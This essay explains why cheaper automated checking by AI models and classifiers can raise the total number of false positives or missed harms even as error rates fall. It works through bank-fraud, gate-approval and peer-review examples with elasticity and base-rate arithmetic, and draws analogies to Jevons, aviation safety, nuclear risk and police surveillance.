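# When Cheaper Automated Judgment Raises the Total Number of Errors Despite Better Accuracy

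## Error rates, error counts and the falling price of a judgment

Banks check payments, social networks check posts, software firms check code changes and scientific conferences check papers, in each case judging whether the item is acceptable. Software does a growing share of this work. It costs much less per item than human checking, so an organisation that used to check a sample can now check everything. The total number of wrong judgments can therefore rise even if the software makes mistakes less often than the people who did the work before.

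In an invented example, a bank handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its clerks have time to check 10,000, which they pick at random, and they misjudge 416, or about 4.2%. The bank then buys a model with half that error rate, about 2.1%. Because the model costs almost nothing to run, the bank uses it on every payment, and it makes 2,080 wrong judgments a month.

That comparison slightly favors the clerks, because they never looked at 90,000 of the payments, and any fraud among those went through. A proper count has to separate the kinds of error.

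### The four outcomes of a check

A check, whether a person or a machine makes it, is one judgment of one item. It can come out in four ways, two right and two wrong. These are the clerks' 10,000 checks:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 80 (correct) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable payments | 396 (false positives) | 9,504 (correct) | 9,900 |
| Total | 476 | 9,524 | 10,000 |

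A false positive is an acceptable item that the check flags, blocks or removes. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items checked that are false positives, here 396 out of 9,900, or 4%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items checked that the check fails to catch, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of the clerks' 476, or 17%. The base rate is the share of checked items that are harmful, here 1%.

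Precision is low despite a false-positive rate of only 4% because fraud is rare. There are 99 acceptable payments for every fraudulent one, so the clerks wrongly flag more acceptable payments than they catch fraudulent ones.

Misses also include harmful items that nobody checked. The clerks' coverage, the share of all payments that they check at all, is 10%, and 900 frauds sit in the other 90%. Adding those gives 920 misses and an error count (the number of wrong judgments in a period, as opposed to their share) of 1,316. The model checks everything, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%:

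| | Clerks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments checked | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 2% |
| Miss rate among checked payments | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 17% | 31% |
| False positives | 396 | 1,980 |
| Misses, including unchecked fraud | 920 | 100 |
| Error count | 1,316 | 2,080 |

The error count rose by 58% even though every ratio improved. Errors among checked items increase whenever the number of checks grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here, the number of checks grew tenfold while the error rate halved. Wider coverage also prevents some misses, which offsets part of this increase.

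The mix of errors also changed. Each month the bank misses 820 fewer frauds but wrongly flags 1,584 more legitimate payments. Whether the bank and its customers are worse off depends on how much a wrongly flagged payment costs compared with a missed fraud. That can't be determined from an error count, which gives both the same weight.

### A prompt that moved the rate and the count apart

In real data, too, a lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer errors. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recent scientific preprints and measured how many of them twelve AI reviewing systems found. They also gave the systems the unaltered originals, 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Panels of language models then decided which of the flags raised on the originals were false, using computer algebra and executed code to check mathematical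 and numerical points.

One of the models, GPT-5.5, ran with both a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report and a prompt with 978 lines of instructions on checking citations, numbers, mathematics and internal consistency. On the machine-learning originals, the short prompt produced 131 flags, 12 of them false, and the long prompt produced 69 flags, 9 of them false. The long prompt therefore produced a quarter fewer false flags, but the share of flags that were false rose from about 9% to 13%.

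Zubeldia and colleagues call this share the false-positive rate, which can be confusing because it is a share of all flags, while the bank's 4% was a share of acceptable payments. The audit's figure is one minus precision if the flags that the panel found ambiguous count as correct.

The share of false flags rose because the long prompt removed many correct flags and only a few false ones. It roughly halved the number of flags about general issues, such as a contradiction between two sections, and those are rarely wrong. Across the stronger systems, the panel judged 3% of them false, compared with 67% of the mathematics flags on the machine-learning papers.

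The long prompt raised the false share, but it also raised the share of planted errors found from 63.9% to 81.1%, so returning to the short prompt because of the false share alone would have been a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the short prompt had the lowest false share on the machine-learning papers, 3.5%, but found only 11.1% of the planted errors. Reviewers are seldom found wrong when they make very few definite claims about mathematics or numbers.

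Three flags over 15 papers could well be chance, and the judges on the panel agreed only moderately about general-issue flags. The arithmetic holds regardless, and cheap checks produce the reverse case, in which the error rate falls and the error count rises.

### What has become cheap

The oldest automated checks are classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories and usually attach a score. More recently, developers have used general language models as judges. They put the criterion and the item in a prompt and ask for a verdict, so a new kind of check no longer requires training a new model. An automatic reviewer combines many such calls to assess a long document. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) ran one at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It went through each paper in five stages, using a code interpreter to test calculations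 and a web search to find related work, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

A human review costs far more than an automated one. For *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers in 2021 and found that the first review of a manuscript took a median of four hours, worth $179 in wages. In the astrophysics half of the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, a review from a single model call cost about 50 cents and took one or two minutes. Their most elaborate system, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes. The human review is between 70 and 400 times as expensive. Journals seldom pay this cost because most reviewers are unpaid, but reviewers' time is limited. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated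 that reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on peer review in 2020.

In the survey after the AAAI-26 pilot, respondents rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, but somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves. About half of the responding reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so it may over-represent people with strong views.

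Checking a short text costs almost nothing. Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* estimates that checking one billion posts a month, of 100 characters each, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost $36,100, or about 0.004 cents a post. The estimate covers the text of the posts and a short explanation for each flagged one, but not the instructions that have to accompany the posts, so a real bill would be higher.

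Cheaper judgments are not always more accurate. Levi, Levi and colleagues, all at the brand-safety company Zefr, had people and six models judge the same 1,500 videos for content that advertisers avoid (*AI vs. Human Moderators*, 2025). Human review cost $974, about 65 cents a video, while the models cost between $25 and $459. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at under 4 cents a video, missed 2% of the risky videos, and the human reviewers missed 3%. But its precision was 84% against their 98%, which works out at roughly 150 false positives among the 677 safe videos, compared with about 15 for the reviewers. The models tested are well behind current ones, so the gap is weak evidence about today's accuracy.

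The test still illustrates how much precision depends on the base rate. More than half of its videos were risky, and the model's precision was 84%. If the model kept the same false-positive and miss rates on a feed where 1% of videos were risky, its precision would drop to about 4%.

Prices continue to fall, though estimates of the pace differ. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of five to ten a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates a quality-adjusted fall of about 70% a year, or a factor of a little over three, and attributes it to new models entering the market rather than to price cuts on old ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices of economy models halve about every 1.1 years, while prices of flagship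 models, the newest and strongest, show almost no regular decline. For routine checking, the price at fixed quality matters most, because deciding whether a post contains a threat does not get harder each year.

Hill (2026) points out in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* that the model call is only part of the price of a check. Someone must also specify the criteria, assemble the evidence and deal with the exceptions. Anthropic's example assumes that the model flags 3% of posts, or 30 million a month. Spending ten seconds on each flag would take a person more than 83,000 hours. Review capacity, the human time for examining flags, appeals and outputs properly, does not get cheaper when the model does.

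### Jevons and coal

The idea that a saving per unit can increase total use is much older than computing. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would not spare Britain's coal. An engine that needs less coal for the same work makes power cheaper, so people find new uses for it and industry expands until the country burns more coal than before. Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use to reduce consumption. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes Keynes, who in 1936 found Jevons's wider argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", but counts the point about efficiency among the pioneering insights of ecological economics.

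Economists use the term "rebound" for the growth in use that follows a gain in efficiency or a fall in price. Suppose a new engine halves the coal needed per unit of work. If the amount of work stays the same, coal use falls by 50%. If the work grows by 40%, the rebound offsets part of the saving, and coal use falls by only 30%. If the work triples, coal use rises by 50%. Only this last case, where the rebound exceeds the saving, is the Jevons paradox.

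The same arithmetic applies to errors. If the error rate halves and the number of checks grows by 40%, errors on checked items fall by 30%; if the number of checks triples instead, they rise by 50%. The analogy with coal is imperfect, because a single improvement lowers both the amount of coal burned per unit of work and the price of that work, whereas the error rate and price of a check can change separately. A model may be only slightly more accurate than a person but a hundred times cheaper, which creates strong pressure to run more checks but only a small reduction in errors per check.

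Elasticity measures how strongly the number of checks responds to their price. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the checks and leaves total spending unchanged. Hill hypothesises that, under certain conditions, organisations will use more machine evaluation as it gets cheaper. Demand for language models in general has grown. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. But checks may account for few of those tokens, and better models and new applications drove some of the growth alongside lower prices.

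### Detectors and gates

Which errors can multiply depends on whether the activity being checked would go on without the check. If it would, the check is a detector, as the AAAI-26 reviewer was. The organisers placed its reviews beside at least two human reviews of each paper, replaced no human reviewer, and had the system give no scores or recommendations. Without it, authors would have submitted the same papers and the committee would still have judged them. Because the number of harmful items is roughly fixed with a detector, wider coverage can only reduce the misses, as it did at the bank, and any rise in the error count has to come from false positives.

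A gate is a check whose approval lets an activity proceed. Hill describes systems in which software may act on its own if a score is above some threshold, and otherwise a person handles the case. A cheaper gate can increase the amount of activity. For example, a company might require an employee to approve each action its AI agent takes, and its employees can handle 1,000 requests a week. If 1% of the requests are harmful and the employees miss 20% of those, two harmful actions a week go ahead. The company then installs an automatic gate that misses only 10%. Because requests no longer have to wait for an employee, the agent makes 20,000 a week. The base rate is still 1%, so 200 of them are harmful, and the more accurate gate lets 20 through.

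## When total errors rise although the error rate falls

The bank got more false positives, and the company's automatic gate let through more harmful actions, because the number of checks grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank. Whether this happens depends on how far the price of a check falls, how much the number of checks grows in response, and how much accuracy improves.

### How much extra checking it takes

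For any period,

false positives = checks × share of acceptable items × false-positive rate

The share of acceptable items is one minus the base rate. Suppose the price of a check falls by a factor of k. With an elasticity of e, the number of checks grows by a factor of kᵉ. For example, if the price falls to a hundredth of what it was (k = 100) and the elasticity is 0.5, the number of checks grows tenfold.

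The cheaper check is also more accurate, which multiplies the false-positive rate by some number r below 1. If the base rate stays the same, the number of false positives changes by a factor of kᵉ × r. It rises when

kᵉ × r > 1, or equivalently when e > log(1/r) / log(k)

If the price of a check falls by a factor of 100 and the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1%, r is 0.2. The number of false positives then rises if the number of checks grows more than fivefold. An elasticity of about 0.35 is enough to produce that growth, because 100 to the power 0.35 is about 5.

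Total spending on checks changes by a factor of kᵉ / k, so it rises only if the elasticity is above 1. At any elasticity between 0.35 and 1, the organisation in this example spends less on checking and its checks are more reliable, yet it wrongly flags more acceptable items. At 0.5, its bill falls by 90% while its false positives double, so you couldn't detect the rebound from the bill alone.

The elasticity above which false positives rise varies with both improvements:

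| False-positive rate falls to | Price falls 10-fold | Price falls 100-fold | Price falls 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| a fifth | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| a tenth | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| a hundredth | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The price elasticity of demand above which total errors rise equals 1 only if the error rate falls by the same factor as the price. If the error rate falls by a smaller factor, the number of false positives can increase even when elasticity is too low for total spending to rise, as it does in the Jevons paradox.

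This affects how to read estimates of demand for language models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run price elasticities just above 1 and saw limited scope for Jevons effects. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the marketplace OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, meaning an elasticity below 1, with some Jevons-like growth among very cheap models. Neither estimate is specific to checks, but even if demand for checks were also inelastic, with an elasticity of, say, 0.5, false positives would still double in the example above. It is harder to say whether the true figure is above 0.35. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues comes from price differences between suppliers of the same model, so it includes customers who only switched supplier. Total demand probably responds less to price.

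### What the condition assumes

The price in the formula has to be the full price of a usable check, a point Hill makes about machine evaluation generally. Using the full price can reverse the result. If human handling accounts for half the cost of each check, even a free model only halves the price. With k = 2 and a false-positive rate that falls to a fifth of its previous level, false positives increase only if the elasticity is above 2.3, and an organisation would more likely end up with fewer of them.

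When harm is rare, assuming an unchanged base rate has little effect on the estimated number of false positives. If the base rate falls from 2% to 1%, the share of acceptable items rises only from 98% to 99%. Precision falls much more. The base rate often does fall as more items are checked, because people with limited time tend to check suspicious cases first.

The formula also assumes that the false-positive rate is the same on newly checked items as on the items used to measure it. A model tested on one kind of payment may do worse on kinds that nobody checked before.

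A constant elasticity is a convenience, and it can't hold indefinitely, since an organisation that checks everything once has no more items to check. Hill imagines a firm that samples 10% of its transactions and moves to checking all of them. Its checks can grow tenfold at most, so its false positives rise only if the new false-positive rate is more than a tenth of the old one. More generally, when a check reaches full coverage of a fixed set of items, false positives rise if

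new false-positive rate > old false-positive rate × old coverage

If a firm that already checked half of its items began checking all of them, and the false positive rate dropped from 5% to 1%, its false positives would fall by 60%. False positives can multiply on a large scale only if coverage starts low, the number of items grows, or each item is checked several times. Hill also mentions the last possibility, in which a proposal might face twenty criteria instead of three, and each criterion is another chance to flag it wrongly.

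### A million items

An organisation receives 1,000,000 items, 1% of which are harmful. Its staff check 10,000 items at random. They catch 80% of the harmful items they see and wrongly flag 5% of the acceptable ones. A model then replaces them and checks every item, catching 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flagging 1% of the acceptable ones.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
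| Harmful items caught | 80 | 9,000 |
| False positives | 495 | 9,900 |
| Misses, including unchecked items | 9,920 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 14% | 48% |
| Error count | 10,415 | 10,900 |

Staff miss 20 of the 100 harmful items in their sample and never check another 9,900. The model reduces misses by about 90%, but it wrongly flags 20 times as many acceptable items because it makes 100 times as many checks at a fifth of the false-positive rate. If each item belongs to a different person, 9,405 more people wrongly have a payment blocked or a post removed.

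Someone with an acceptable item is more likely to be wrongly flagged under the model than under human staff, even though the false-positive rate fell. The chance of a wrong flag is the chance that the item is checked multiplied by the false-positive rate. Human staff checked 1% of items with a false-positive rate of 5%, so the chance was 0.05%. The model checks every item with a false-positive rate of 1%, so the chance is 1%. The individual's risk has risen by a factor of 20, as has the total number of false positives. To keep that total at its old level while checking everything, the model would need a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a hundredth of the staff's.

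The error count, by contrast, barely moves. It rises by about 5%, and whether it rises at all depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | False positives | Misses | Error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 → 9,990 | 992 → 100 | 1,492 → 10,090 |
| 1% | 495 → 9,900 | 9,920 → 1,000 | 10,415 → 10,900 |
| 2% | 490 → 9,800 | 19,840 → 2,000 | 20,330 → 11,800 |

False positives multiply by 20 in every row, while the number of misses that wider coverage can remove is proportional to the number of harmful items. Where harm is rare, there are few misses to remove, so total errors rise almost sevenfold. At a base rate of 2%, total errors fall by 42%. The break-even base rate for these accuracies is just above 1%, so an organisation that doesn't know its base rate can't tell whether the model will raise or lower its error count, even if it knows both error rates exactly.

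### The same numbers at a gate

In the example so far, the check detects harmful items, and the number of those items is fixed at 10,000. Coverage matters so much here that even a very poor model would reduce the misses. A model that caught only 1% of the harmful items would find 100, while the staff find 80.

Now suppose the items are requests that can't go ahead without approval. Staff have time to decide only 10,000 requests, so people make only 10,000. When a model decides instead, people make 1,000,000. The base rate and the accuracies are the same as before.

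| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Acceptable requests approved | 9,405 | 980,100 |
| Acceptable requests refused (false positives) | 495 | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests approved (misses) | 20 | 1,000 |

The model's column has the same 9,900 false positives and 1,000 misses as before. Compared with human staff, the model reduced misses from 9,920 to 1,000 as a detector, but as a gate it raises them from 20 to 1,000, because with human staff the other 9,900 harmful requests would never have happened. Both kinds of error increase with the gate, even though the harmful share of approvals falls from 0.21% to 0.10%.

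Few gates are this hard to bypass. Employees who get tired of waiting for approval may run an AI agent on a private account, where nobody checks it. Some of the additional 990,000 requests might therefore have gone ahead unchecked under the old arrangement, and any harmful ones would have been hidden misses. If just 10% had done so, they would have included 990 harmful requests, enough for the model's gate to result in slightly fewer misses than the staff's. Predicting how a cheaper gate will change the number of misses therefore requires knowing what people would have done without it, which is usually much harder to measure than the gate's accuracy.

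*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives an example of a gate in public administration. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications to a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, since 3 × ½ is 1.5. The growth comes from applications becoming cheaper to produce, whereas in the company's case the approval itself became cheaper, but the arithmetic is the same. A tripling is plausible. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and Naito cites trade press that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. However, that figure covers a single month, and it counts patent applications rather than drug applications.

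Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) gives an earlier and more extreme version, in which a drug regulator's applications grow from 1,000 to 100,000 a year while its error rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. Harmful approvals rise from one a year to ten. The error rate here is the chance that an application leads to the approval of a harmful drug, so it combines the base rate with the miss rate. Better screening lowers it, but many weaker applications would raise it. If the added applications were twice as likely to be for harmful drugs, the regulator would have to cut its miss rate to a twentieth of its original level to achieve the tenfold improvement.

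Small business lending is a real case of a gate that became cheaper. In *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit*, Berger, Frame and Miller (2002) studied what happened when US banks used automated scores to judge small business borrowers. For credits under $100,000, scoring was associated with more lending, higher average prices and greater risk. They interpreted this as a net increase in loans to marginal borrowers who would otherwise have received no credit. Lending grew, as the gate model predicts, but the mix of borrowers also changed, so it would have been wrong to assume an unchanged base rate. A riskier loan is also not necessarily an error, because a bank that charges more for it may have judged the risk correctly and decided to take it.

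### Counts or rates

With a detector, counts and rates seem to conflict largely because of the choice of denominator. The number of wrong flags per check falls, but the number per acceptable item rises with the total. The conflict is harder to resolve when activity grows, because each item can then be safer even as the number of failures increases.

Air travel is an older example. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) noted that the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation, 0.3 per million departures, had stayed low but flat for two decades, so accidents would increase with traffic. Boeing projected that if the global rate did not change, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years, rather than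 proposing fewer flights.

Arkansas Online (2007) reported at the end of that period that the domestic rate had dropped by about 65%, though its per-departure figures imply somewhat less than 60%. Either drop would have been enough to reduce the number of fatal accidents. The commission had cited a forecast of more than 800 million US passengers in 2007, up from a little over half a billion. If departures had grown at the same rate, about 60%, the expected number of fatal accidents would have fallen by roughly a third.

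Safety planners for nuclear power have derived the acceptable accident rate from an acceptable number of accidents. MIT (2003) considered a threefold expansion of the world's reactors by 2050. At a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, 40,000 reactor-years of operation would produce four expected accidents. The study group thought the number should be one or less, so it recommended a tenfold lower frequency. Deutch (2026), in *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment*, does a similar calculation for 1,300 reactors running for 60 years each. At one serious accident per 100,000 reactor-years, they would have 0.78 expected accidents. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 54%, not the 80% Deutch reports, because 0.78 is an expected count rather than a probability.

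In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito applies the same reasoning to AI, answering the objection that weak human oversight is acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people. In high-loss domains, Naito writes, "tolerance is set by the absolute number of consequential failures". The claim covers only fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish the right answer, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone may submit. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, for example, because the institution controls the caseload.

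One reply is that the number of correct decisions rises too. Applications for new drugs presumably include useful ones, and a regulator that handles 100 times as many will approve more of those. A patient who dies for lack of a useful drug is as much a victim as one killed by a harmful drug. At the gate with a million requests, the model lets through 980 more harmful requests than the staff did, but also 970,695 more acceptable ones. If benefits and harms simply add up, the expansion is worthwhile unless a harmful request does more than about 990 times as much damage as an acceptable one does good. The staff approved 9,405 acceptable requests and 20 harmful ones, so their gate was worthwhile only if that ratio was below 470. Anyone who thought the staff's gate worthwhile on these terms should therefore think the model's better.

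People harmed by something that went unchecked rarely complain to the organisation that failed to check it. Naito concedes something close to this in discussing the costs of limiting submissions, writing that undetected errors fall on patients, litigants and users of the scientific record "who never appear before the institution". This matters most when a detector is judged simply by counting its false positives. In the million-item case, 9,405 additional people can point to a wrong decision about them, while most of the 8,920 people whom the model spares from harm will never know it.

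These replies succeed where harms are additive, so that the thousandth failure does about as much damage as the first. In nuclear power, they aren't. Deutch expects an accident anywhere to shut down reactors everywhere for some time, so a single failure could deprive society of much of the benefit of the reactors that work. In such cases it makes sense to limit the total number of failures, however many correct decisions accompany each one.

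Naito's drug example needs a similar argument and doesn't quite have one. Naito treats one harmful approval a year as tolerable and ten as a systemic crisis, without showing why the harm should jump somewhere between them. Perhaps the public would stop trusting the regulator, or doctors would stop prescribing new drugs. That would be a good reason for a ceiling, but such a loss of trust would have to be shown empirically for each field. One more wrongly removed post or delayed payment seems unlikely to bring down the whole system.

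### Weighing the two errors

A blocked payment may cost its owner an awkward moment at a till or a missed rent payment, and a missed fraud may cost ten pounds or someone's savings, so the error count's equal weighting is seldom right. Giving each false positive a weight of 1 and each miss a weight of w turns the million-item case into a comparison of total harm:

| Harm of a miss relative to a false positive | People | Model | Change |
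|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1,487 | 10,000 | 6.7 times as high |
| Equal | 10,415 | 10,900 | 5% higher |
| Ten times | 99,695 | 19,900 | 80% lower |

The model adds 9,405 false positives and removes 8,920 misses, so it reduces total harm if a miss is more than about 1.05 times as harmful as a false positive (9,405 / 8,920). For the bank, with 1,584 more false positives and 820 fewer misses, that ratio must exceed about 1.9.

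People disagree about such weights, but an organisation's past behaviour narrows the range. The staff in the million-item case wrongly flagged 495 items to catch 80 harmful ones. Leaving aside wages and any deterrent effect, that was worth doing only if a miss was at least 6.2 times as bad as a false positive. At that weight the model is far better than the staff, since it wrongly flags only 1.1 items for each harmful one it catches. By the same argument, anyone who found the old checks worthwhile has to prefer any detector that catches more harmful items at a higher precision, as long as the weights stay fixed.

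The weights may change, though. An automatic system might freeze an account where staff might have telephoned the customer about a suspect payment. And 9,900 wrong flags can overwhelm an appeals office that handled 495 without trouble, so each mistake takes longer to correct. In the million-item case, assuming a miss does 6.2 times as much harm as a wrong flag by the staff, the model loses its advantage if each of its wrong flags does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as one of theirs. Freezing an account for weeks could easily be that much more harmful than a telephone call.

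The sums also don't measure how the harm is distributed. If the false positives fall mostly on one group and the benefits go mostly to another, a lower total will not reassure the people the model keeps flagging. An organisation can partly address this by compensating them quickly, but it first has to find out which of its 18,900 flags were wrong.

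## Why a lower price leads to more checks

How strongly the number of checks responds to price depends on which items are worth checking at each price. An organisation that weighs only its own costs will check an item if

chance that the item is harmful × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > price of the check

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a month, and each fraud costs it $500. A check catches 90% of frauds, so checking a fraudulent payment saves the bank $450 on average. The value of a check then depends on how common fraud is among payments of that kind:

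| Kind of payment | Number | Share fraudulent | Average loss avoided per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payments to foreign accounts | 10,000 | 2% | $9.00 |
| First payments to domestic accounts | 90,000 | 0.2% | $0.90 |
| Unusual payments to familiar accounts | 300,000 | 0.02% | $0.09 |
| Regular bills | 600,000 | 0.002% | $0.009 |

At $5 a check, only first payments to foreign accounts are worth the money. As the price falls, the bank works its way down the table. With a false-positive rate of 1% throughout, the results are:

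| Price of a check | Kinds of payment checked | Checks | Frauds caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | first | 10,000 | 180 | 98 |
| 50 cents | first two | 100,000 | 342 | 996 |
| 5 cents | first three | 400,000 | 396 | 3,996 |
| half a cent | all four | 1,000,000 | 407 | 9,995 |

Each price cut leads the bank to check another, larger group of payments with less fraud in it. The last 600,000 checks catch 11 frauds and wrongly flag 6,000 bills. Precision drops from 65% to 4%, although the check is as accurate as before. The elasticity drops from 1 at the first price cut to 0.4 at the last, because the bank runs out of payments to check.

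Sorting payments by risk has a cost too. Once a check costs less than the sorting, the bank may as well check everything.

### Costs that the payer does not bear

A wrongly blocked payment also costs the customer, say, $20 in lost time and late fees. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each check costs customers about 20 cents on average, and the bank's accounts don't include this cost. If the bank counted everybody's costs, it would check a payment only if the average loss avoided exceeded the price of the check plus those 20 cents.

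When a check cost $5, the omission hardly mattered. At half a cent, the cost to customers is 40 times the price, and it changes which payments are worth checking:

| Kind of payment | Loss avoided | Price of the checks | Cost to wrongly flagged customers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payments to foreign accounts | $90,000 | $50 | $2,000 | $88,000 |
| First payments to domestic accounts | $81,000 | $450 | $18,000 | $62,600 |
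| Unusual payments to familiar accounts | $27,000 | $1,500 | $60,000 | −$34,500 |
| Regular bills | $5,400 | $3,000 | $120,000 | −$117,600 |

The bank gains $2,400 a month by checking regular bills, and its customers lose $120,000. If everyone's costs are counted, the bank should check only the first two kinds of payment. It would then make a tenth as many checks, with a tenth as many false positives, and still catch 84% of the frauds it catches by checking everything. A further price cut would not change this. Even a free check is worthwhile only where at least one payment in about 2,250 is fraudulent, because below that level the 20 cents that each check costs customers outweighs the fraud it prevents.

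The bank does bear part of the cost if customers complain or leave. If each wrong flag cost it $2, it would stop checking regular bills but would still check unusual payments to familiar accounts. If it had to pay customers the full $20, its calculation would match the one that counts everybody. *The Headless Firm* (2026) similarly describes the cost of an AI agent's task as the cost of computing plus the expected liability for errors. That liability remains even if computing becomes free. OpenAI's formula for a worthwhile code-review comment also includes the cost of a false alarm, but there the customer is the one who suffers it.

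Whoever pays for the checks can also run too few of them. If a fraud harms other people as well as the bank, checks prevent more harm than the bank counts. In this example, free checks on unusual payments to familiar accounts would be worthwhile if each fraud did more than about $1,100 of total harm, instead of $500. For the same reason, a social network that loses little when a scam reaches its users may check too few posts, even at a low price.

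### When expense protected people

As long as checks were expensive, the bank's customers were safe from wrong flags on their regular bills. Lawyers in the United States have made a similar argument about police surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, though for different reasons. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

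Alito gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what federal agents would spend to follow a suspect continuously for 28 days:

| Method | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

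Bankston and Soltani draw on the legal scholar Harry Surden's theory that high costs act as a kind of right, because they prevent intrusions that no law forbids. When technology removes the cost, lawmakers can replace it with a legal restriction. Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. The GPS tracker easily meets this threshold, but the beeper does not, since it costs a little over a third as much as five cars. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They also respond to the objection that their rule punishes the police for being efficient, saying that efficiency is welcome but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

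These estimates show that surveillance became cheaper, but not that police did more of it. Bankston and Soltani cite a survey of more than seventy police agencies, 83% of which used GPS to track suspects, but it doesn't show how many more people they tracked than before. The estimates also leave out equipment and the work of reviewing the location data, so the full saving was smaller. Surveillance also harms people in a way that a payment check mostly does not. A person whom the police track for a month loses privacy even if nobody draws a wrong conclusion from the data. Counting only false positives therefore understates the harm done by checks that intrude on private life.

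### Cheap prediction, and a model built for cheap decisions

Hill starts from 2019 work by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, which described machine learning as a fall in the cost of prediction. A decision also requires a set of possible actions and a judgment about what each outcome is worth. When prediction becomes cheaper, organisations may use more of it, reorganise work around it and value the other parts of a decision differently. The bank's model can predict the chance of fraud, but somebody still has to judge that a wrong block costs a customer $20, or the bank in effect sets that cost at zero.

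Hill asks whether the same could happen to evaluation, meaning the judgment of whether an item meets some criterion. Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 and named after Jevons, prompted the question. A developer sends Jev a document with one or more questions, and it returns numbers rather than text: the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list or a score on a scale.

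TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, while existing language models cost $0.20 to $10 for the same amount of input. These are the vendor's figures, and they somewhat overstate Jev's price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano costs $0.05 per million input tokens, though its output is not free (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Almeida concedes that the company cannot prove its price is unsubsidised, but expects it to fall further. Competition may also lower prices, since Microsoft has released a rival for the same kinds of task, as Smith (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*.

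In *What Is Jev?*, the newsletter writer Karo (2026) measured a cost of $0.000126 for a request with four questions. At $20 an hour, five seconds of a person's time costs about 220 times as much. If the model call were the bank's only expense, checks at Karo's price would pay for themselves even with only one fraudulent payment in 3.6 million.

### How checks multiply

Full coverage limits growth only if each item gets one check. Hill lists several other ways in which an organisation could use more evaluation, and their effects multiply. For example, a consultancy writes 10,000 reports a month. An editor picks a tenth of them and judges the final version of each against three criteria, which makes 3,000 judgments. The consultancy then switches to a cheap model:

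| Change | Judgments a month |
|---|---|
| Checks all reports instead of a tenth | 30,000 |
| Checks each report at five stages of drafting | 150,000 |
| Applies twenty criteria instead of three | 1,000,000 |
| Has a second model check every verdict | 2,000,000 |

The number of reports has not changed, but the number of judgments has grown more than 600-fold.

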